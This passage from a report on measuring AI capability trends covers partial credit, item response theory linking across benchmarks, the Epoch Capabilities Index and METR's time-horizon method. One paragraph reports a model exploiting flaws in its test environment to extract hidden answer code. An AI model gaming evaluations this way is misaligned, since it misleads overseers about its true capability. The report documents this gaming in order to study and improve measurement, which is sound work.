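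A score of 80% on this task could overstate how close the third model is to finishing, because the two remaining steps make up half of the expert's work and may determine whether the result has any value. The score also can't double again, so any growth rate based on the percentage has to fall from here on, even if the models keep improving as fast as before. Converting the scores to logits helps with this ceiling but doesn't determine how much each step should count.

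It is probably most honest to publish the completion rate for every step and calculate the trend under several weightings. The choice of weights doesn't matter much if the resulting trends roughly agree. If they disagree as much as in this example, the data show that models improved but allow only a rough estimate of how fast.

### When one step blocks the rest

In a chain of steps, a model that can't do step 5 never gets to try step 6, so its score stays at four steps even if it could have done all the later ones. AISI had this problem with Cooling Tower, a second range, built around industrial control systems. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version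 of the same model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts by May 2026.

AISI also points out that the step where a model stalls doesn't show why it stalled. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stopped. It may have lacked the specific skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan. These explanations lead to different forecasts, since the next release could gain a missing skill and complete many more steps at once.

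Testers can get around a blocked step by starting the model from a correct intermediate state, as in the single-step test for scoring artefacts. Suppose an old model passes the first of four stages 40% of the time and, when started from the right place, passes the others 20%, 10% and 10% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives an estimated success rate of 0.08% for the whole task. With 100 runs per stage, the typical error of that estimate is about half its value. If testers instead ran the whole task 400 times, they would see no successes 73% of the time.

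The multiplication assumes that a clean starting state is as good as one the model reached by itself. A model that reaches stage 3 on its own may have left errors behind, or may have learned something useful on the way. It may also know a route to the goal that skips a stage. Højmark and colleagues found that a milestone method often underestimates the true success rate, though less severely than expert best-of-N does.

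### What transcripts add

A transcript is the full record of a run, including the model's messages, the commands it ran and their output. It can show why a model scored zero, which even a detailed set of milestones may not.

Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 failed 12 of its runs because it kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 failed only 2 that way. But o1 gave up or submitted too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. Pass-or-fail scoring gives all 63 runs the same score. The two sets of failures aren't fully comparable, because o1 solved more of the tasks and its remaining failures came from harder ones. Still, a drop in pointless repetition could raise scores on many long tasks.

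Transcripts can also identify structural zeros. The GPT-3 model that METR tested scored 0.00 on both HCAST and RE-Bench. In one run, it still wrote commands in the wrong format after a reminder from the software. At least part of its zero therefore came from being unable to operate the test software. Partial credit would not have helped, because the model never got far enough to make progress on the tasks.

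Some successes are also false. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any public model METR had run on the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR warned that the measured result depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. Partial credit has the same problem, since a model that finds the hidden tests can earn points for steps it didn't complete.

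It may be possible to estimate ability directly from transcripts. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this at the top of the scale, using only tasks that the models had solved. A language model compared pairs of transcripts. The researchers calibrated its judgments on older models of known ability, then used them to predict how 16 newer models would perform on harder tasks that the judge never saw. The squared error was about a fifth of that from assuming that each newer model was as able as the average older one. Simpler methods, such as measuring a transcript's length and style or grading each transcript separately, did not reliably beat that assumption.

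It is less clear whether this works when models score zero, because a judge would have to compare failures and might overrate long, confident ones. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 also underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, when a trend analyst would most have needed an accurate reading. The method depends on the models' reasoning, which developers of closed models often withhold. With that reasoning removed from the transcripts, the error grew three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science.

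## Placing models on one scale through overlapping tests

Old models that score zero on today's hard tests often have published scores on easier ones, which can help place them on the same scale as much newer models. If a 2023 model and a 2024 model have useful scores on an easy test, and the 2024 model and a 2026 model have useful scores on a hard one, the 2024 model connects the other two. Exam boards use the same idea, called linking, to compare students who sat different papers.

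### Ability, difficulty and slope

The simplest version of item response theory is the one-parameter logistic model, or Rasch model. It is the logistic curve from the beginning of the report, applied to a single question:

ln(p/(1−p)) = θ − b

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If two models attempt the same question, b cancels when we subtract one equation from the other, so the gap in their log odds equals the gap in their abilities, whichever question we use. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) uses this to compare how well models answer the same questions in different languages. It assumes that translation doesn't change a question's difficulty, so any difference in log odds reflects a difference in the model's ability between languages.

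The two-parameter model adds a slope a, also called discrimination:

ln(p/(1−p)) = a(θ − b)

A question with a slope of 2 separates strong models from weak ones twice as sharply as one with a slope of 1. As *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out, the more able model still has the better chance on every question. But the gap in log odds between two models is the slope times the gap in their ability, so we need to know the slope to calculate how far apart they are in ability.

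### Models that fail every question

A score of zero has no finite logit. Maximum likelihood also gives an ability estimate of minus infinity, because lowering the ability θ always makes failure on every item more probable.

A prior, meaning an assumption made before seeing the scores about which abilities are plausible, makes the estimate finite. The estimate then depends mostly on how wide a prior the analyst chose. If a model fails 50 tasks of difficulty 0 and the prior is a bell curve centred on 0, the most probable ability is −3.9 when the prior's standard deviation is 2, −5.1 when it is 4, and −6.6 when it is 10.

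An easier test is much more informative. Suppose the same model solves 15 of 50 tasks that are 4 logits easier. That result alone puts its ability at −4.85. Adding the 50 failures on the hard tasks only lowers the estimate to −4.88, because a model of this ability would fail all of them about two thirds of the time anyway. The estimate depends on knowing that the easy tasks are 4 logits easier, and measuring that gap requires models with useful scores on both tests.

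### A chain of three models

Suppose models A, B and C came out a year apart and took two tests of 100 tasks each, both with a slope of 1.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Ability relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| B | 90% | 5% | 3.6 |
| C | 100% | 60% | 6.9 |

A and C can't be compared directly, because at least one of them has the minimum or maximum score on each test. On the easy test, A scores −1.4 logits and B scores 2.2, a gap of 3.6. On the hard test, B scores −2.9 and C scores 0.4, a gap of 3.3. Adding the gaps puts C 6.9 logits above A. The models' scores on the hard test alone are 0, 5 and 60, but linking the two tests through B shows nearly equal progress in each of the two years.

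The chain also predicts the scores that weren't used to build it. Model A should solve about 0.15% of the hard tasks, so it would score zero 86% of the time.

The estimate of 6.9 has a standard error of about 0.65 logits. B's two scores account for three quarters of the error variance, because B scored near the top of one test and near the bottom of the other. This problem is common when linking tests of very different difficulty, since the models that connect them tend to have such extreme scores on both.

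The assumption about slopes matters even more. If the hard test had a slope of 2, C would be only 1.7 logits above B, and progress would seem to have halved in the second year. We can't tell from these three models which slope is right. A fourth model that scores 95% on the easy test should score 10% on the hard test if the slopes are equal, and 19% if the hard test's slope is 2. But its lead over B on the easy test would be 0.75 logits, with a standard error of 0.57, so adding one model would do little to show which slope is right. Estimating slopes reliably requires many models with scores on both tests.

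### Linking 38 benchmarks

Ho and colleagues linked 179 models through 38 benchmarks. They treat each benchmark as one long question and fit

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the logistic curve, C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. They used average scores because results for individual questions are often unavailable. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two halves would double its influence on the fit.

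The data contain 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all the combinations of model and benchmark. To ensure enough overlap, Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They then chose the parameter values that minimised the squared errors in the predicted scores, with a small penalty on large values. This method can handle zeros, but they add little information, because once the predicted score is 0.1%, lowering it further hardly improves the fit.

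The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 1 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The fit used no release dates, so it didn't force a linear trend. When Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, leaving out random benchmarks each time, the median was 0.54 and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64.

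That trend starts in 2023, because earlier data are sparse. Adding about 100 older scores lowered the estimate to 0.42 units a year. Progress may have been slower before 2023, or the scale may measure older models badly. The longer series puts GPT-4 0.6 units above GPT-3 and GPT-5 about 1 unit above GPT-4, although many people found the first jump more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that sparse data may partly explain this mismatch.

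They also tested how well the trend would have forecast later models. A straight line fitted to data up to September 2024 slightly underestimated the following year's models. They deliberately chose a difficult cutoff, just before reasoning models began to set records. Including data from before 2023 made the forecast worse.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The original release drew on nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). That is 24 points above GPT-5, slightly more than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

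This gives a rough test of the earlier trend on newer models. Converted to ECI points, 0.55 units a year is about 13 to 16 points, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet defines 130. Continuing from GPT-5 at that rate would give 166 to 170 by November 2026, so the trend again seems to have underestimated progress. The comparison is only approximate because Epoch AI has since changed its method. (It puts the trend since the first reasoning models at 14 points a year.)

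In 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model to give better-justified uncertainty estimates and allow direct comparisons between models (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the new procedure, which keeps the same curve but estimates a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. A model's published score is the average of its plausible capability values, with a 90% interval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because they define the scale, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

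The prior on capability is flat over a very wide range, so it would do little to constrain the estimate for a model that scored zero on everything. Epoch AI avoids this problem by including only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for differences in scale between benchmarks. It then uses all of those models' scores, even zeros.

The new method has the odd side effect that a zero can be evidence against very low ability. The method describes the noise in scores with a beta distribution, which can't produce exact zeros, so Epoch AI changes any score below 0.1% to 0.1%. The size of the noise varies by benchmark. For a model expected to score 50%, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, which is in the middle of what Epoch AI's prior allows. On that benchmark, an expected score of about 1.2% fits a replaced zero best, and an expected score of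 0.01% fits about 45 times worse. If the method simply counted failures, a lower expected score would always fit a zero better.

The four middling scores probably limit the effect on a model's estimated capability. The effect could be larger on the slopes and difficulties of very hard benchmarks, where most scores are zero.

### Older models are measured worst

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a similar scale from 4,605 scores of 782 models to measure how fast the price of AI falls when capability is held constant. The estimates were more precise for the most capable fifth of models, with a median standard error of 0.084, than for the least capable fifth, with 0.187. Zhu had expected the best models to have the least precise estimates because they saturate so many tests. Newer models were also measured more precisely: the median standard error was 0.197 for 2024 releases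 and about half that, 0.097, for 2026 releases.

Estimates tend to be more precise for leading models, mainly because laboratories and leaderboards run more tests on them. Capability alone explained about 13% of the variation in standard errors, and adding the number of scores raised this to 69%. The least precisely measured model had a standard error of 3.3, about 25 times the median.

A trend line needs precise estimates at both ends, so sparse data on old models can distort it as much as noisy data on new ones. Sparse data is easier to fix than saturation, because evaluators can run old models that are still available on more of the easy tests that newer models have taken.

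### One dimension of ability

Linking assumes that a single number describes each model's ability. If a linking model is unusually good at one of the two tests, the estimated distance between the models it links will be wrong. Suppose the hard test in the earlier example is about programming, and B is 1 logit better at programming than its general ability suggests. B then looks closer to C than it should, and the estimated distance from A to C is 1 logit too short.

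Ho and colleagues found differences of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than their fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which includes images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Still, one number per model predicted most scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fit explained an average of 81% of the variation.

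Zhu also compared the scale with abilities estimated from answers to individual questions on five benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.73, but the correlation on chess puzzles was only 0.10. A scale built from many benchmarks can therefore summarize overall ability well but be almost useless for measuring a particular skill.

One remedy is to let models differ in which questions they do well on. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* gives each model and each question a position in a shared space, in addition to the usual ability and difficulty. The closer a model is to a question, the higher its predicted chance of answering correctly. These positions are extra parameters, which are hard to estimate when most old models have only a few scores.

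Using many linking models tends to cancel out the particular strengths of individual models, but not strengths shared by a whole generation. If newer models are especially good at mathematics and programming, and most new benchmarks test those skills, the scale will probably overstate how fast general ability has grown. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning.

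### Stable difficulty

A linking test must also be equally hard for every generation of models, and it becomes easier for newer ones if its questions leak into their training data. Suppose B scored 90% on the easy test but would have scored 80% without the leaked questions. The measured distance from A to B is then 0.8 logits too large, and so is the distance from A to C, even though C's own scores are accurate.

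Ho and colleagues looked for signs that developers had tuned their models to particular benchmarks. Among benchmarks from 2024 onwards, they compared those that major laboratories had reported in their announcements with those the laboratories had not. Capability estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, about a fifth of a year's progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, so the difference is weak evidence of tuning.

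Zhu found more signs of problems in older tests. In Zhu's scale, ten benchmarks connect models from before and after July 2024. On six of the nine that could be tested, models of similar overall ability but from different years performed differently. Leaked questions could explain this, but so could other differences between generations. Developers themselves had also reported 40% of the scores on the ten linking benchmarks, compared with 19% on the others.

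These results don't necessarily conflict, since Ho and colleagues tested only recent benchmarks. But any estimate of how much models have improved since 2022 or 2023 depends on older benchmarks too, so it is less certain than the narrow intervals around the trend suggest.

### Whether the scores only rank models

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Critics object that benchmark scores only show which model is better. They argue that the distances between models come from the curve the analyst assumed, so the scores can't support claims about the speed of progress.

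The one-parameter model itself shows the problem. If S is e raised to the power θ and T is e raised to the power b, the formula becomes

p = S / (S + T)

Measuring ability as S = e^θ instead of θ leaves every prediction unchanged, so no benchmark result could show which scale is right. But three models from successive years with θ of 0, 1 and 2 have S values of 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so progress is steady on the θ scale and accelerating on the S scale.

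The shape of the curve is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-shaped logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it predicted scores equally well. Near the floor, the choice of curve can change whether progress appears to speed up or slow down. Suppose B had scored 1% on the hard test instead of 5%. With the logistic curve, the gain from B to C would be 40% larger than the gain from A to B. With straight lines of equal slope, it would be 16% smaller.

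Zhu refitted the scale without the six suspect benchmarks and found that this changed the relationship between capability and price much more than the measured rate of progress. The ranking of models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998, and the average capability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations either way. But the estimated fall in the price of AI at constant capability shrank from about 59% a year to 32% when Zhu treated each capability estimate as exact. Under the method chosen in advance, the change was smaller and could have been due to chance.

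The best reply to the objection is that the distances have a testable meaning. On any test that follows the logistic curve, equal steps in ability produce equal steps in log odds. Epoch AI gives expected scores for two benchmarks of the same difficulty. As a model goes from 140 to 145 to 150 on the ECI, its expected score rises from 25% to 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and from 39% to 49% to 59% on WeirdML, a machine-learning test with a gentler slope. On each test, the two steps are the same size in log odds. If real scores showed equal steps on one benchmark and very unequal steps on another, the scale would be wrong, even if it still ranked the models correctly.

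This is a good answer to the claim that the scores only rank the models. It doesn't show that equal steps are equally useful or impressive, or that progress is "really" linear. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, an outside scale based on how long tasks take humans. The same models can therefore show linear growth in ECI points and exponential growth in hours.

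Some measures of speed depend only on the order of the models, not on the distances between them. The best public models took 29 months to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's, and any scale that keeps the models in the same order gives the same figure. The same is true of how many months one developer is behind another. Acceleration does depend on distances, because measuring it requires comparing the size of one gain with another.

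## How time horizons are measured, from GPT-2 onward

A time horizon measures a model's ability in a unit from outside the benchmark, the time a skilled person needs for a task. In 2025, METR used this unit to plot models that score zero on modern agent tasks alongside models that solve many of them. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) got a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3 (2025) got 110 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are improving rapidly at skills relevant to AI research and development, and that these skills are getting harder to measure.

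### METR's procedure

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks that a program can score. They took 97 from HCAST and 7 from RE-Bench, and wrote 66 much shorter ones.

They then timed people on the tasks, mostly professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. These people made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so a task that took one person 30 minutes and another two hours counts as one hour. RE-Bench tasks all count as eight hours. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 HCAST tasks.

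People often failed long tasks, so leaving out failed attempts probably makes those tasks look shorter than they are. Kwa and colleagues left out these attempts because many people seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to models. For example, the pay scheme rewarded giving up early and moving on to another task. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%.

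The choice of people to time matters even more. On a few issues in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The models' success rates matched the contractors' times more closely, so a one-hour horizon refers to an hour's work by a skilled newcomer to the project.

Next, Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task and marked every run as a pass or a fail. For each model they fitted the curve

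p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where p is the probability of success, t is the task's length in human time, and σ is the logistic function. The fit finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Each task in a family of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so that large families don't dominate. With natural logarithms, the same curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, p is 50% for any slope β, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The last step is to plot the logarithm of h against the model's release date.

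This is close to item response theory, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. But here the difficulty comes from how long people take, so it is known even for a task that every model fails. METR can also calculate a model's horizon without using any other model's scores. On the linked scales of Ho and colleagues and Epoch AI, by contrast, the difficulty of a very hard benchmark is uncertain until some models start to solve it.

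The horizon depends on the whole curve, so it can differ from the task length at which a model actually passes half its runs. *How to game the METR plot* cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 59 minutes although it succeeded almost 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours. It solved no tasks of two to four hours, and those failures lowered the curve.

### Short tasks for GPT-2 and GPT-3

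If a model fails every task, the best-fitting h is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. The earliest models would have failed every task in HCAST and RE-Bench, so METR wrote the 66 short tasks called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), which take people between 1 and 30 seconds.

| Model | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.40 | not run, set to 0 | not run, set to 0 |
| GPT-3 (stand-in) | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
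| GPT-3.5 (stand-in) | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.00 |

The original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available, so METR tested later models that OpenAI described as equivalent and plotted them at the original release dates.

SWAA has five families of tasks. Three are multiple-choice, with questions such as which of four files most likely contains a password, or which team should look into an alert. The other two ask for one missing word of code or the answer to a simple sum. METR chose these because software work and the longer tasks both involve such steps. METR wrote the tasks without running any model on them, so SWAA avoids the selection bias of benchmarks like Humanity's Last Exam. It dropped five of the original 71 tasks because more than one person got them wrong.

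GPT-2 couldn't process enough text at once to work with METR's software for the longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored it zero on all of them, reasoning that the far more capable model they used in place of GPT-3 had also scored zero. They report that removing these zeros had a negligible effect on the results.

Under the formula, with a horizon of 2 seconds and a slope of 1, GPT-2 would have a 0.8% chance of success on a four-minute task and less than 0.1% on a one-hour task. Failure on these longer tasks is already almost certain, so adding failures on them hardly changes the fit, and the short tasks determine the horizon.

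### What GPT-2's two seconds rest on

GPT-2's horizon depends mostly on its 40% score on SWAA. If the 66 tasks were independent, the standard error of that score would be about 6 percentage points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the tasks come from only five families. The horizon is also at the low end of the range of task lengths, where METR had few tasks.

Some of GPT-2's successes were probably lucky guesses, which METR's curve does not account for. If every SWAA task had four options, correcting for guessing would lower GPT-2's score from 40% to 20%. With a slope of 1, the horizon is proportional to the odds of success, so it would fall from 2 seconds to about 0.75. This overstates the effect, because two of the five task families are not multiple-choice. Kwa and colleagues say guessing affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and makes no meaningful difference to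 the paper's results.

METR also timed the short tasks differently. Its usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt, too much for a two-second task. For SWAA, METR's own employees used a special web page, and the clock started only after they had read the general instructions. On HCAST tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If half of a ten-minute task was spent this way, SWAA's method might have timed it at five minutes. The difference in timing makes the longer tasks look too long compared with the short ones, so it probably exaggerates the growth in horizons between GPT-2 and the first models that could do the longer tasks.

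There are also few tasks with lengths between those of the two sets. Most SWAA tasks take 2 to 15 seconds, and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes. GPT-3.5's stand-in passed 95% of SWAA and 1% of HCAST, so its 50% point falls in this sparse range and depends heavily on the assumed curve. Kwa and colleagues observed a jump in success rates between the two sets, which could reflect a real difference in difficulty, the change in how tasks were timed, or the need to use tools on the longer tasks.

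These problems matter much less for the trend than for GPT-2's own horizon. There are 11.7 doublings between 2 seconds and o3's 110 minutes. In a post on the method's limits by one of the paper's main authors, METR (2026) argues that it makes little difference whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 or 3 seconds. Starting from 0.5 seconds gives 13.7 doublings and starting from 3 gives 11.1, so the average doubling time changes by about a fifth. That is a small effect for a sixfold uncertainty in the starting point, but it is larger than "little difference" suggests when judging whether progress has recently sped up.

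Later data haven't reduced this uncertainty. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January 2026, it didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, partly because running them would have required substantial changes to the software, so the first three points on METR's plot still come from the 2025 measurements.

### A constant chance of failure

The logistic curve is only one way to describe how success falls with task length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler one, in which a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

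p = 2^(−t/h)

If long tasks were chains of steps like the 20-step example earlier, doubling the length of a task would square the probability of success. A model that completes a one-day task half the time would complete a two-day task a quarter of the time.

Ord compared the fits by eye and found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic one, although it has one adjustable number per model instead of two. Ord called for a formal test.

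*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a rationale for the logistic curve. With a slope of 1, METR's formula becomes h/(h + t), where h is the model's time horizon and t is the task's length. The same formula predicts the winner of a game from the players' Bradley–Terry scores, which are closely related to chess ratings. Here the players are the model and the task, and the task's score is its length.

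By February 2026, Ord no longer assumed a constant failure rate. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* describes a reanalysis that used the Weibull curve, p = 2^(−(t/h)^k). When k is 1, this is the constant-rate curve, and when k is below 1, the chance of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. For every model, k was below 1, and most values were around 0.6.

The curves agree near the horizon and diverge far above it:

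| Task length | Constant rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of h | 93% | 84% | 91% |
| h | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 × h | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| 4 × h | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 × h | 0.1% | 6% | 9% |

These differences change what a score of zero implies. Suppose an old model fails 50 different one-hour tasks, so the upper bound on its success rate is 5.8%. Its horizon could be as long as 15 minutes under the constant-rate curve, but at most about 4 minutes under the logistic curve, a difference of about two doublings.

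The failure rate can fall even if models don't become more reliable as they work. Ord had pointed out in the first paper that some tasks may be easier per minute than others. Suppose a model has a half-life of 4 hours on half of all tasks and 15 minutes on the other half. It would pass 45% of one-hour tasks and 9% of ten-hour tasks. A single constant rate fitted to the one-hour result would predict about 0.04% at ten hours. The failure rate in this example is constant within every task, but the average over all tasks looks more like the logistic column.

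### 50% and 80% horizons

METR also reports an 80% horizon, the length of task that a model is predicted to complete four times out of five. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was 15 minutes, compared with 59 minutes at 50%. For the models in the original paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. The logistic curve gives it as

h × (1/4)^(1/β)

which is a quarter of h when β is 1 and less when the curve is flatter. A constant failure rate would make it about a third of h, so the measured gap is somewhat larger than Ord's original model predicts.

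The gap is wide partly because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, had uneven results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It solved about a third of them every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. A model can reach 80% success only on tasks short enough that few are of a kind it always fails.

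Errors in the human times widen the gap further. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' own estimates are within a factor of four. If a two-hour task is listed as ten minutes, a model's failure on it looks like unreliability on easy work and lowers the 80% horizon.

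Failures on very easy tasks can also distort the 50% horizon. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on the shortest tasks, so a few unexpected failures there flatten the fitted curve. METR tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 by changing the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The flatter curve had predicted higher success rates on long tasks, which METR's set barely covers.

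METR's original procedure had a related mistake, which METR corrected in March 2026. A penalty in the procedure made every curve slightly too flat, which tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones.

The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same speed. This would happen if each model's failure rate were constant throughout a task and that rate kept halving across models, because each halving would double both horizons. In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec (2025) treats the match as a puzzle and tries to explain METR's data with a model of sequential steps. The match is only limited confirmation of the trend, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. If the slope hardly changes between models, the 80% horizon is always about the same fraction of the 50% one. In METR's tests, a single slope shared by all models best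 predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

Statisticians disagree about the level of the 80% horizon. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimates task difficulty separately from human time and distinguishes two meanings of 80% success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is about 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but only 0.8 minutes for a task chosen at random, because some short tasks are very hard. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. The results probably differ because the second statistical model treated estimated task lengths separately from measured ones. The random-task definition is more useful to someone deciding what to delegate, but the estimates depend too much on how a statistical model handles noisy times to be reliable yet.

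### Why 99% is out of reach

Many jobs need far more than 80% reliability. For a model with a 50% horizon of two hours, the three curves imply:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 39 minutes | 104 seconds |
| Logistic, slope 1 | 30 minutes | 73 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 18 minutes | 6 seconds |

According to Ord, logistic and Weibull curves fit METR's data about equally well, but their estimates of the time horizon at a 99% success rate differ 20-fold. Choosing between them would take far more easy tasks.

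METR's post on the method's limits estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. The rule of three gives the same number for a failure rate of 1%. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

Tasks near the 99% horizon would also be very short, so they would pose the same difficulties as SWAA. METR notes that such tasks are harder to design and to get reliable human times for.

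### Whether two seconds and two hours measure the same ability

The tasks at the two ends of the scale have little in common on the surface. A two-second task requires one choice or one word. A task of an hour or more might require writing a program to convert data after working out the rules from examples. The longer task needs planning, tool use and recovery from mistakes, none of which GPT-2 had to show. Kwa and colleagues found that newer models reason better, use tools better and adapt better after errors. SWAA can hardly measure tool use or the ability to adapt after errors.

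Human time nevertheless predicts difficulty well over the whole range, explaining about 80% of the variation between tasks in models' average success rate. Kwa and colleagues also fitted a trend to models from 2023 to 2025 using only HCAST and RE-Bench, then extended it back to 2019. The extended trend matched the early models' horizons within the margin of error. This only modestly supports a single scale, because the shorter trend's error bars were so wide that a quite different history would also have fitted.

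GPT-2's horizon relies on differences of a few seconds between the shortest tasks, where human time is much less informative about difficulty. The Bayesian reanalysis that separated difficulty from time found a cluster of short tasks that were unusually easy for their length. Its author suggests that a difference of a few seconds is almost no guide to how hard such a task is for a model. People may take four seconds over one question and two over another just because the first is longer to read.

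A model's time horizon also depends on the kind of task. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software work. Short visual tasks would have given the early models very different horizons, or none at all. METR used brief text questions about software, which kept the subject roughly constant as task length changed, but the skills tested still changed with length.

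Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, applies the objection that scores only rank models to every existing measure of AI capability. Seconds and hours are real units, but a gain from 2 to 4 seconds isn't necessarily as large as one from 2 to 4 hours. On METR's curve with a slope of 1, both gains double the odds of success on every task. But for a model at GPT-2's level, that would raise the odds on a two-hour task from 1 in 3,600 to 1 in 1,800, far too small a change to detect in eight runs per task. Nobody can check whether the early doublings brought models any closer to completing two-hour tasks, so the claim that they did depends on the curve.

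## What moves an estimated doubling time

Estimated doubling times for time horizons range from about 70 days to seven months, which is the difference between 37-fold and roughly threefold growth in a year. The estimates vary this much even though most come from METR and cover many of the same models.

The first two lines below and the last come from Kwa and colleagues. The third through sixth come from METR's January 2026 release of Time Horizon 1.1, a larger task set. The November 2026 figure comes from Kinniment and colleagues.

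| Tasks and period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original METR tasks, 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 3.4× |
| The same, without the short tasks and pre-2023 models | 172 days | 4.4× |
| Original tasks, models since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6× |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Original tasks, models since 2024 | 109 days | 10× |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |
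| METR's harder tasks, November 2026 | about 110 days | 10× |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 70 days | 37× |

The choice of success curve usually matters least, changing the doubling time by around 10% when the trend covers several years. Errors in the human task times change it by less than 10% if they affect all tasks alike, but uneven errors can change it much more. Replacing part of the task set shortened the doubling time by about 20%. Starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts it by about half, and switching to another kind of task can change it tenfold.

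### Fitting the line

To estimate a doubling time, METR plots the base-2 logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line:

log₂(horizon) = a + b × date

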